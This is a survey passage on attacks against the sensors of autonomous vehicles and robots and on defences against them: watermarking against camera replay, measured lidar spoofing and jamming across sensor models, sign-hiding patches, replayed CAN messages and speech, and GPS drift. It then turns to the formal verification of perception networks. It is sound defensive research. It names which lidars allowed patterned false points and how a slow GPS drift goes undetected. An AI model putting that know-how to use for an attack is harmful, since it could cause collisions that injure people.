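An image has no simple formula of this kind, because a small movement of a robot arm changes thousands of pixels. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) uses two trained networks instead. One compresses each image and its depth measurements into 64 numbers. The other uses the commands the arm received, including the watermark, to predict these numbers for the next four images. The residual is the difference between the predicted numbers and those computed from the images that arrive.

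Their variance formula is the matrix form of the one above, with b replaced by a matrix that gives the effect of each command on each number. It is an approximation that assumes current commands roughly match the recorded ones and the watermark's effect is proportional to its size.

The test ran entirely in simulation. A UR5, a common industrial robot arm, reached for a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and the controller ran at 30 steps per second. After two seconds, the controller began to receive images from another episode that had started in a matching state. The detector accumulated the residuals and converted them into a probability of attack.

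| Result in 30 simulated episodes | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Replay detected, with no alarm before it began | 0 | 29 |
| False alarm in an episode without a replay | 0 | 6 |

The median detection delay was 1.23 seconds. In the remaining replay episode, the detector raised alarms both before and after the attack began.

In a separate test, a supervisor stopped the robot arm once the estimated probability of attack stayed above 90%. The stopping controller ignored the camera and relied on the arm's motion sensors. The robot came within three centimetres of the human arm in 20 of 30 replay episodes without the supervisor and in none with it. The supervisor raised the minimum clearance from 2.3 to 12.2 centimetres. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack had begun.

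False alarms are the main obstacle to using this detector. Six false alarms in 30 is a rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%. If one episode in 1,000 involved an attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine. The detector without the watermark had no false alarms, but this is no advantage because it raised no alarms at all.

The watermark may also interfere with the task. Commands range from −1 to 1, and the watermark's standard deviation can reach 0.3, although training usually favors a smaller value. In the RobustVLA tests, much smaller random command errors made a robot fail many more tasks. Those tests used a different controller, but they show why task success should be reported alongside the detection rate. Parameshwaran and colleagues do not report task success.

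The method assumes that the attacker can't observe the watermark, because an attacker who could might in principle supply images that respond to it correctly. It also assumes that the joint sensors are trustworthy. But trustworthy joint sensors might expose many replays without a watermark, because they give the robot arm's true position while the old images show it somewhere else. The study did not compare its detector with this simpler check. The watermark would still be useful when the robot arm's position happens to match the old images and only the human arm has moved, provided the image also shows the robot arm's response. A camera that freezes by accident would also fail the watermark test.

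### Lidar spoofing, assumed and measured

A lidar measures distance by timing its reflected pulses, so an error of one nanosecond shifts a point by 15 centimetres. A basic receiver can't distinguish its own echo from another laser's light. If an attacker's pulse arrives while the receiver is accepting echoes, the lidar may record a false point or miss a real one.

Early studies of such attacks nearly all used one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. Several assumed that an attacker could place about 200 false points in any chosen pattern, such as the rear of a car. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) checked this assumption in a study of nine lidars. The table gives the point-injection results for seven of the nine.

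| Lidar | Relevant feature | False points injected | Chosen pattern possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | Fires one laser at a time | 6,523 | Yes |
| VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| OS1-32 | Random pulse timing | 28 | No |
| Helios 5515 | Random pulse timing | 3,203 | No |
| Horizon | Random pulse timing | 19,182 | No |
| Realsense L515 | Random pulse timing | 321 | No |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |

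The assumption that an attacker can inject 200 points in a chosen pattern underestimated what was possible on the VLP-16 and overestimated it on the other sensors. On the VLP-16, Sato and colleagues injected more than 30 times as many points. A nearby car produces about 2,000 points, so the attacker could imitate the whole car without having to find a special pattern that confuses the detection network. Defences that rely on a false car being unusually sparse could therefore fail. Control over the injected points was imperfect, with position errors of about 10 centimetres within a frame and 35 centimetres between frames.

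An attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire to place false points in a pattern. Random pulse timing prevents that prediction. If the firing time varied unpredictably by 100 nanoseconds, false points would scatter over 15 metres. Pulse fingerprinting gives the lidar's pulses a pattern that the receiver checks for in the echo. On the VLP-32c, two lasers fire together and the attacker's pulse affects both, so false points come in pairs at the same distance.

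The counts in the table measure different abilities, because the attacker synchronised the pulses with the two Velodyne lidars but fired at random at the other five. The 19,182 points on the Horizon are therefore noise rather than a convincing object. Weak randomisation leaves the attacker more control than strong randomisation, so a feature's name on a data sheet does not show how much protection it gives.

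Attackers can hide an object without synchronisation by flooding the receiver with pulses, so that genuine points move to random distances or disappear. Sato and colleagues found that this could remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough for five cars. The newer features made it much harder to create a false obstacle, which might cause needless braking, but attackers could still hide a real one, which might prevent necessary braking.

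Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended spoofing tests to moving vehicles in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, and developed an adaptive attack that also works against lidars protected by pulse fingerprinting.

Simulated tests have begun to use these measured limits. *ATLAS* (2026) adds lidar attacks to recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset. For false objects, it varies the number of points and whether the object moves with the car or stays in one place on the road. For hidden objects, the width of the attacked sector determines the expected share of points removed. Both kinds of attack begin and develop over several frames, since perception software combines information over time.

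A changed point cloud does not always lead to a collision. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats* that systems that combine cameras and lidar are built on the assumption that at least one sensor is usually reliable. How much the camera helps depends on the design. In the FADE tests, Apollo's camera often failed to make up for a faulty lidar.

### A second secret in the laser pulse

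Software that examines the finished point cloud can detect an attack but can't restore a genuine echo that the lidar has already discarded. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore proposes reconstructing the scene from the full received signal, before the lidar reduces it to points. The paper describes the points after a flooding attack as nearly random noise, with no structure left for recovering the scene.

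*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) instead strengthens the fingerprint. A timing-only fingerprint uses two pulses with a random gap between them, and the receiver accepts only echoes with that gap. But a flood contains so many pulses that some pairs will have nearly the right gap by chance, so Nonaka and colleagues also vary the relative strength of the two pulses.

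As an invented example, suppose ten attack pulses arrive, forming 45 pairs, and each pair has a 2% chance of matching the gap. If we treat the pairs as independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60%. If only one pair in 20 also has the right strength ratio, the chance per pair falls to 0.1% and the overall chance to about 4%.

Distance does not invalidate the strength check, because both pulses travel the same path. If they leave the lidar with strengths of 5 and 3 and return a thousandth as strong, the ratio is still 5 to 3. This holds as long as the receiver's output is proportional to pulse strength and does not saturate.

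In the test, a spoofer attacked a prototype lidar that was scanning a pedestrian 40 metres away. The new check raised the share of measurements that survived the attack from zero to 73%, and the pedestrian reappeared in the point cloud. The researchers scanned the scene twice under attack, with a different laser strength each time, and applied the check to the stored data afterwards rather than during scanning. They worked indoors and tested only the flooding attack.

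An attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would copy both the gap and the strength ratio, so they would pass the fingerprint check. But Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues explain in their background discussion that relaying can only add delay, so the false object can't appear closer than the attacker's device and has to appear in the same direction.

### Fooling one frame and fooling the car

Assumed and measured attacks can also be compared for traffic signs. The attacker attaches a printed patch to a sign or puts up a fake sign, changing what the camera records. In earlier studies, such patches often hid a sign from research models, including models the attacker had not used to design the patch.

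In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published attacks, designed patches for each with two research models, and tested the patches on stop signs and speed limit signs. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations, each run three times.

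The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car model, so the low average does not mean that every car resists these attacks.

Most of the cars kept a sign in memory after it was out of view, which the earlier studies had not accounted for. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most.

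This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to add one. A patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the real sign. A false sign has to work only once. If there are m such moments and the attack succeeds at each with an independent probability x, then:

**P(the sign stays hidden) = xᵐ**

**P(a false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ**

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the sign stays hidden in 3.1% of approaches, and a false sign appears in 96.9%. A conventional score, which averages over frames, would be 50% in both cases.

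The average also doesn't show how success varies with distance. One of the three hiding attacks worked in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. Wang and colleagues measured all three outdoors, using the research models the patches were designed for, and then calculated the success rate for a car with memory.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Calculated for a car with memory |
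|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The calculated rates for hiding signs were between 11.0% and 14.5% on models that the attacker had not used. SIB also includes a method for making false signs. With memory taken into account, this method succeeded 87.6% of the time on the intended model and 64.2% on others, although it had ranked below SIB's hiding attack on frame averages. A defence that relies only on remembering signs would therefore protect against hiding but make false signs more effective.

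The formulas treat the moments as independent, which is doubtful, because the same patch in the same light is likely to succeed or fail several times in a row. Hiding a sign would then succeed more often than the formulas give, and adding one would succeed less often.

Memory also can't explain every failed attack on commercial cars. The car without this memory resisted all six attacks meant to hide stop signs, while two attacks fooled a car that had the memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor. Differences between the commercial and research models may matter as much.

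The test speed also affects the hiding rate. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h), at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph (48 km/h). If the car can detect a sign from 50 metres and has one chance per second to store it, and the patch works 90% of the time on each chance, the formula gives a hiding rate of about 10% at the test speed and about 67% at 30 mph. The slow tests may therefore understate the danger at normal speeds. Each combination was also run only three times, and an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs in about 5% of tests.

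### Replayed messages and speech

An attacker can copy commands as well as sensor data. Many cars use a controller area network (CAN), in which each message has an identifier that indicates its content. The basic standard includes nothing that proves who sent the message, so an old brake or steering message can still be valid in form when it is sent again at the wrong time.

A cryptographic code can prove that a message came from someone with the right key, but a copy of the message includes the same valid code. The sender therefore adds a counter to each message and calculates the code from the message and counter together. If the receiver has already accepted message 5,000, it rejects a copy of message 4,200. An attacker can still hold back a message and deliver it late if no newer one has arrived, so urgent commands also need a time limit. The fixed identifiers that stopped repeated ticket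 updates in Xu's experiment work on a similar principle.

Authentication protects the message but not the measurement inside it. If a lidar records a false echo, it may send the result in a correctly authenticated message. Network security and sensor checks are therefore not substitutes for each other.

Even a newly made false command can escape notice, depending on which sensors the system monitors. Eslami and colleagues analysed commands that turn a car while leaving its monitored output unchanged. Their simplified model assumes constant speed and has two variables, sideways velocity and yaw rate (how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis).

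| Output that the system monitors | Effect of the hidden command |
|---|---|
| Yaw rate | The sideways deviation dies away |
| Sideways acceleration | The deviation dies away or grows, depending on the balance of the front and rear tyres |
| Both | No such hidden command exists |

Worn rear tyres, for example, could allow the deviation to grow. Monitoring both outputs removes this type of attack without new hardware, because one inertial sensor can measure both. It doesn't stop an attacker who can replace both readings as well as the commands.

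Replayed speech is also genuine but old. A voice-controlled system may check whether a command comes from its owner by comparing features of the voice. A recording of the owner has the same features, so this check alone can't show that the owner is speaking now. A command that was harmless when first spoken may also be dangerous when replayed. For example, "Open the gripper" is safe when the gripper is empty but dangerous when it is holding something heavy.

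A liveness check tests whether a person is speaking into the microphone, for example by checking for distortions that a loudspeaker adds. The system can also ask the speaker to repeat a random phrase, which serves the same purpose as a watermark because an old recording will not contain the phrase. Synthetic speech can contain it, so this defends against recordings but not against every imitation. If a robot takes written instructions, these checks have to run before the speech is converted to text, because the text carries no evidence of its source. Hostile text in an agent's tool results differs from both recordings and imitations because the attacker needs neither an old message nor a familiar voice.

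### False positions

In a simulator, testers can imitate attacks on satellite positioning such as GPS by changing the reported position before the driving software receives it. Denial removes the reported position, an offset adds a constant error at once, and drift adds an error that grows slowly.

Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second and receives a position every second. Its software predicts each position from the last accepted one and rejects a new position more than two metres from the prediction. Without GPS, it uses dead reckoning, which adds up the measured movements since the last known position, with an error of up to 1% of the distance travelled. (The numbers are invented.)

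| Simulated attack | Result of the check | Position error after 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | No position to check | Up to 7 metres |
| Sudden offset of 10 metres | Rejected | Up to 7 metres |
| Drift of 0.2 metres per second | Accepted every time | About 10 metres |

Denial is an explicit fault, so the software can slow or stop the car. The offset becomes an explicit fault once the check rejects it, but if the offset is already present when the car starts, the check has no earlier position to compare it with. Drift remains a silent fault because each accepted position becomes the starting point for the next prediction. Testing only sudden offsets would make this check appear much better than it is.

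A better check also keeps a second position estimate, made by dead reckoning, that ignores GPS for longer. After 50 seconds, the drifting position is about 10 metres from the true one and the second estimate is off by at most 7, so the gap between them may reveal the attack. A drift of 0.1 metres per second would produce an error of only 5 metres in that time, which is too small to distinguish from the dead-reckoning error.

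The same approach can protect a vehicle that finds its position by matching successive lidar scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds false points in a changing pattern, so that the matching software calculates the wrong movement. The attack works even in cities and indoors, where the many genuine features often defeated earlier attacks. The paper's defence detects the attack and reduces the position error by comparing the calculated movement with dead reckoning from inertial sensors. Because the attack needs a coordinated pattern, random pulse timing and fingerprinting would probably make it harder, as they did for attacks that added false cars.

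A simulated GPS attack that changes only the final position can show how the car responds to a false position, but not whether a real receiver would accept the spoofed signal. The early lidar studies had a similar gap because they assumed that an attacker could place points at will. Later measurements showed that this was possible on the VLP-16, the model those studies had used, but on none of the other lidars in the table.

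## Formal verification of systems with learned perception

A test covers only the inputs tried, whether they come from faults, recordings or attackers. The collisions that Sadeghi and colleagues found, for example, needed errors so specific that random sampling would rarely produce them. Formal verification instead tries to prove that no input within a stated set causes harm, even if the set is infinite. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, so its value depends on how well the model and the set match reality.

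### Bounding a network's output

A verifier starts with a range for each input and works out the range of each neuron's output in turn. For example, if a neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1) and x lies between 0.4 and 0.8, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.6. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 0.6. This holds for every x in the range, even though the verifier calculated only with the two end points.

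These simple ranges soon become too wide. Suppose the next neuron computes y − x, and the result has to stay below zero. If we use only the ranges, the upper bound on the result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the proof fails. But y reaches 0.6 only when x is 0.8, so the result can never be 0.2.

Many verifiers therefore enclose each neuron between two straight lines, which preserve some of the connection between y and x. Over this range, y is never above the line 1.5x − 0.6. The result y − x is then at most 0.5x − 0.6, which is no more than −0.2, and the proof succeeds. For the lower bound, the verifier can choose among several lines:

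| Line below y | Lower bound on y − x |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 2x − 1 | −0.6 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last bound is exact, because y − x equals −0.5 when x is 0.5. Some verifiers search for the best slope automatically.

A verifier can also split the range at 0.5. Below that point y is zero, and above it y is 2x − 1, so neither part needs an approximation. But each further neuron of this kind can double the number of parts, and a perception network has thousands of neurons.

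A bound that is too wide never produces a false proof, but it leaves the question open because the verifier can't determine whether the harmful values really occur.

### The input set as a fault model

For a camera network, the usual input set contains all images that differ only slightly from a given one. If N is the network and x₀ the original image, the verifier tries to prove:

**If every pixel of x is within ε of x₀, then N(x) is within δ of N(x₀).**

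Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, tried to verify a network for a small robot car on toy roads. The network takes a 112 by 112 pixel greyscale image and estimates where the centre of the road is. For perturbations of one image up to ε = 0.001, a verification tool could show only that the horizontal estimate stays between pixels 9 and 107. At ε = 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image. Training the network to satisfy the requirement hardly changed the bounds.

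Bukhari and colleagues take these wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. This is weak evidence, because the tool's approximations could also have widened the bounds. Finding an image within the limit that moves the estimate across the picture would be much better evidence.

The limit ε defines a fault model that includes any combination of pixel changes up to ε and excludes larger changes, including most of the camera faults in the driving tests. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and fog with a brightness of 0.8 is blended into the image with a weight of 30%. A dark pixel with the value 0.2 then becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, a change of 0.18, which is 18 times the limit of 0.01. Glare can turn a black pixel white.

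Raising ε to 0.18 would bring this pixel within the limit, but the set would then also contain countless images that no weather could produce, and the output bounds would be useless. It is better to describe the fog with one number, its density t:

**pixel in fog = (1 − t) × clear pixel + t × fog brightness**

The verifier can then bound the output for every t between 0 and 0.3. All the pixels change together, as they do in real fog, so the set is much smaller.

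A frozen frame also needs its own description, because the image is correct but out of date. To include this fault, the model has to track both the car's current position and its position when the camera froze.

### TaxiNet and its counted errors

Each estimate affects where the vehicle takes its next image, so a bound on one estimate does not show whether the vehicle stays on course. Researchers have studied this closed loop with TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to it.

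In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its errors, rather than analysing its 24 layers. They divided the taxiway into five bands and the heading into three classes. The table shows the results for heading.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
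|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

These percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model with a finite number of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to any other. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight. TaxiNet places it in the correct band with probability 0.842, in the band to the right with 0.148, and in the band to the left with 0.010. The controller steers straight if both estimates are correct, but also if it believes that the aircraft is too far right and already heading left, or the reverse:

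**P(steer straight) = 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 ≈ 0.61**

In the same way, the aircraft turns right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12. Either turn takes it into the next band with a new heading, where a different row of the table applies. A program called a model checker repeats this calculation for every state and step, and calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course. For 30 steps, this takes less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the network's size.

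The chain requires the images to be representative of those in operation. It also assigns zero probability to any combination that never occurred, such as an estimate on the right side from an image in the far left band. There were 398 images from that band, so by the rule used earlier for series of safe runs, the true rate of this error could still be about 3/398, or 0.8%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, but these left out the combinations that never occurred, and the calculation did not finish within two hours for more than four steps.

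Another weakness is that the chain draws a new, independent error at every step. This affects an added safeguard that checks the network's internal values and takes another image if they look suspicious. About 18% of images fail the check, and the system aborts after ten failures in a row. If the failures are independent, this happens about three times in 100 million attempts. But if an image fails because the taxiway is dark, the next nine will probably fail too, and the system will abort.

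### Bright and dark images

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but 53.87% of the dark ones. The paper models each condition with a separate Markov chain and connects the chains in sequences of two stretches, each 20 steps long. The table gives the highest probability of an error if the aircraft starts centred and straight in at least 90% of cases.

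| First stretch | Second stretch | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model uses all the images together, as the earlier study did. Its result is ten times the figure for an aircraft in good light and little more than half the figure for one in the dark. Pooling in effect picks the lighting at random at every step, so a dark image is often followed by a bright one that lets the aircraft correct its course, whereas a real taxiway stays dark for many steps. The separate chains therefore capture one important reason why errors come in runs, although they still treat errors within each lighting condition as independent.

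The same method, applied to a simulated model race car with a laser scanner, gave a failure probability of up to 33.8% on a course of four left turns, compared with 6.9% for four right turns.

Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for journeys of unknown length. If the error probability is at most ε in each stretch, and each stretch leaves the aircraft well enough placed for the same limit to apply to the next, then for k stretches:

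**P(error) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ**

With an ε of 0.01 for bright stretches, the upper bound on the probability is about 10% for ten stretches and 63% for a hundred. If bright and dark stretches can come in any order, the published ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 97% after ten stretches. The true probability can be much lower.

Watson and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute values, because the model is so coarse that a single wrong turn near the centre moves the aircraft a whole 3.2-metre-wide band. The large difference between bright and dark is more credible than any single percentage.

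### Deriving the requirement for perception

Verification can also start from the safety requirement and work out which estimates would satisfy it. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed only the controller and the aircraft's motion, leaving out the camera and the network. They first checked that the aircraft stays safe when every estimate is correct. Their algorithm then marks the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway and works backwards to find every state from which no estimate could prevent this. Removing these states leaves the weakest requirement on the estimates, which permits every sequence that keeps the aircraft safe and forbids the rest.

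In the Markov model of the same system, for example, an aircraft already heading left exceeds the permitted angle if it turns left again. Any estimate that makes the controller turn left in that state is therefore forbidden, but other wrong estimates may be harmless.

This proof uses no measured error rates, but it doesn't show that TaxiNet meets the requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest checking the requirement with a monitor during operation. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, which the network is meant to estimate. If it uses only the network's estimates, it has to reject every sequence of estimates that could be dangerous for some possible true position, so it will also reject sequences that would have been safe.

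### Image generators as surrogates

Another approach keeps the perception network in the proof and replaces only the camera. No formula turns a car's position into a camera image, so researchers train a second network, called a perception surrogate, to do it. The verifier analyses both networks together with the controller and the equations of motion. By contrast, the perception error models in the driving tests skipped the perception network and produced object lists directly.

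Early surrogates were generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish their images from real ones. A GAN receives the vehicle's position and a few random numbers, called latents, which let it produce different images for the same position. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a verifier that joins the generator and the controller to preserve the connection between position and command. The verifier can also combine several control steps into one larger network.

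A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which weather or light is included in a proof that covers latents between −0.01 and 0.01. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that latents also make the proof harder, because they add images the camera would never produce. Their deterministic world model has no latents and generates exactly one image for each position.

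The image generator was trained with two goals. The first is to reproduce the pixels that most affect the controller, which were identified by covering small patches of the image and recording how much the command changed. The second is for the controller to give nearly the same command for the generated image as for the real one. In a simulated hill-climbing task with a car, adding the second goal reduced the average error in the command from 0.248 to 0.018, although the images became slightly less accurate.

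On four simulated tasks, the deterministic model gave bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a GAN did. Part of this gain comes from the model producing only one image per position. It can't represent a change in the light, so the proof covers only one appearance of each scene. If the second training goal has too much weight, the model also starts to fit the particular controller instead of the camera. At the highest weight tested, the image error was 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as without the second goal, while the commands were hardly more accurate than at a hundredth of that weight.

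*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) presents a compromise in which each latent of the world model is a physical quantity with a stated range. The main experiment has only one latent, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The position determines the geometry of the image, and the sun's height changes its brightness and colours, altering many pixels together as the density t does in the fog example.

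### Following a braking car

Akinwande and colleagues tested their method on a car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and the controller combines this with the car's exact speed to choose a braking command u between 0 and 1. With distance d in metres and speed v in metres per second, each step of 0.05 seconds changes the state as follows:

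**new distance = d − 0.05 × v**

**new speed = v − 0.05 × (2.53 + 5.40 × u)**

The starting distances go up to 60 metres and the speeds up to 30 metres per second. The team divided them into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and examined each cell in up to four ways:

1. **Falsification.** The program simulates 5,000 random starts and lighting conditions from the cell, then searches further near promising ones. If any run ends in a collision, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
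2. **Forward analysis.** The verifier encloses all states that the car could reach after one step in a box, then does the same for the next step, until the car has stopped or a collision can't be ruled out. If the result is inconclusive, it improves the bounding lines or divides the cell into smaller parts, up to 36 for nearly all cells and 144 for three of them.
3. **Symbolic analysis.** The verifier treats several steps as a single function instead of drawing a new box after each one.
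4. **Backward analysis.** The verifier starts from the collision and encloses all the states that could lead to it. If the forward box at some moment does not overlap with these states, the car is safe from then on.

A single forward step shows why the boxes grow. Suppose the car is 30.0 to 30.6 metres away and drives at 12.0 to 12.3 metres per second, and the verifier has bounded the braking command between 0.4 and 0.7 (invented values). The lowest possible new speed is 11.68, from the lowest speed and the hardest braking, and the highest is 12.07, from the highest speed and the gentlest braking. The range has grown from 0.3 to 0.38. The controller may brake harder when the car is faster, but the box doesn't record this connection. The resulting overestimate can build up over as many as 238 steps.

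Symbolic analysis keeps such connections but requires a lot of computation. Backward analysis shortens the path that the boxes have to cover. In this model, for example, a car moving at 1 metre per second stops within about 0.2 metres even without braking, so the verifier can stop once the box contains only states where the car is slow and at least a metre from the obstacle.

### What "resolved" includes

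The team applied the procedure to a greyscale version of the task, using an existing GAN, and to a colour version, using its own world model.

| Result | Earlier verifier, greyscale | New procedure, greyscale | New procedure, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Cells found unsafe | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Cells unresolved | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 374 | 1,043 | 550 |

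The earlier verifier had left 38% of the greyscale cells open, and the new procedure resolved them all. In the colour version it resolved over 80%. A cell counts as resolved when the procedure has either proved it safe or found a collision. About 65% of the greyscale cells are safe, and the other 35% each contain at least one unsafe start.

In many cells, the outcome doesn't depend on the perception network at all. Even full braking takes about 57 metres to stop the car from 30 metres per second. At the other extreme, the model slows the car by 2.53 metres per second every second without any braking, so from 10 metres per second it stops within about 20 metres on its own. A calculation from these equations gives roughly the following split:

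- about 3,300 cells contain a start from which no braking could prevent a collision;
- about 3,770 cells are safe even if the controller never brakes;
- about 2,900 cells depend on what the network and the controller do.

Most of the unsafe cells therefore result from the brakes' limits rather than perception errors. The split also changes the meaning of the colour result, because if the procedure has already settled all the cells in the first two groups, it has resolved only about 1,100 of the 2,900 cells that depend on the network, or less than 40%.

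Of the 1,825 open colour cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed for lack of computing time. These cells may be the harder ones. In the greyscale version, the last 20% of the cells took 880 of the 1,043 GPU-hours, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if it followed the same pattern.

Backward analysis proved the most cells safe, 3,774 in greyscale and 4,216 in colour. Symbolic analysis added three in greyscale and none in colour, and the team doesn't yet know why it added so few.

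The colour result also applies to a changed perception network. The original benchmark uses an attention network, which combines information from different parts of the image in a way that is hard to bound. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a simpler convolutional one for the main colour result, then compared three networks with 10 GPU-hours each:

| Perception network | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
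|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small attention network | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention network of the original size | 10 | 0.166 m |

The most accurate network was the hardest to verify. A developer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may therefore get a stronger proof but a car that judges distances less accurately.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof covers every image that the surrogate can generate for the stated range of conditions. It applies to a physical car only if the real camera's images lead to the same behaviour and the rest of the model is accurate.

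Akinwande and colleagues compared their surrogates with images from the CARLA simulator that they had not used for training. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the colour world model had a typical pixel error of 0.118, compared with 0.191 for the corresponding GAN. This is a clear improvement, but the remaining error is still more than ten times the pixel change of 0.01 that defeated the proof for the toy road. The greyscale GAN had an error of 0.186, so the only fully resolved version of the task uses one of the less accurate surrogates. (The comparison may be unfair to the GANs, because their training images are unpublished and may have come from different scenes.)

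Pixel error doesn't directly measure the error in the proof, since the perception network may ignore many of the pixels, so Geng and colleagues also compared whole trajectories. In their braking task, the car's states with the surrogate differed from those with the simulator's camera by an average of 4.45% of their range. This average can't support a proof, which requires a limit that holds for every image. If someone could show that each real image lies within a known distance of a generated one, the verifier could add that distance to its input set, though its bounds would be wider. Geng and colleagues leave a weaker, statistical limit for future work.

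The colour proof also assumes the following:

- The sun's height is the only thing that changes the appearance of the scene. Fog, dirt on the lens and a frozen frame are outside the set.
- The brakes follow the equations exactly, so a wet road is outside the set too.
- The computer makes no errors. This excludes the hardware faults described earlier, and the team doesn't claim protection against rounding errors in the software that calculates the bounds.

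The model is stricter than reality in that it lets the sun's height change freely from one step to the next. A safe cell is therefore safe even if the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith within 0.05 seconds. However, a few of the unsafe cells might be unsafe only because of such impossible jumps.

A system's probability of failure is a sum over faults. A valid proof shows that the probability of failure is zero under every condition in the stated set, so only conditions outside the set contribute to the sum. If the proof's assumptions fail on one trip in 10,000, a car that starts in a safe cell has a collision on at most one trip in 10,000. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Akinwande and colleagues estimate how often their assumptions would fail on a real road.

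## How far simulators and digital twins agree with physical tests

Simulated fault tests and proofs based on generated camera images depend on how well a model matches the physical system, so engineers run some tests both in simulation and on hardware. They can compare the sensor signals, the perception system's output, how the vehicle or robot behaves, and whether it passes the test. Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others.

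### Different images, same verdict

Suppose an automated car drives at 14 metres per second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 14 metres to stop. It passes the test if it stops before it reaches a pedestrian. The physical car takes 0.2 seconds longer than the simulated one to process an image, and travels another 2.8 metres in that time. (The numbers are invented.)

| What testers compare | Crude graphics, pedestrian 30 metres ahead | Realistic graphics, pedestrian 15 metres ahead |
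|---|---|---|
| Sensor signals | Images clearly differ | Images look almost the same |
| Perception outputs | Same detection, 0.2 seconds later on the physical car | Same detection, 0.2 seconds later on the physical car |
| Behaviour | Stops 16 metres short in simulation and 13.2 metres short on the track | Stops 1 metre short in simulation but hits a dummy at 18 km/h on the track |
| Verdict | Pass in both | Pass in simulation, failure on the track |

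The delay is the same in both cases, but it changes the test result only when the car has little room to spare. More realistic images would not have revealed the delay. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that real and synthetic images that look alike to a person can produce different internal representations in a trained network. Visual inspection therefore can't establish even that perception will agree between simulation and physical tests.

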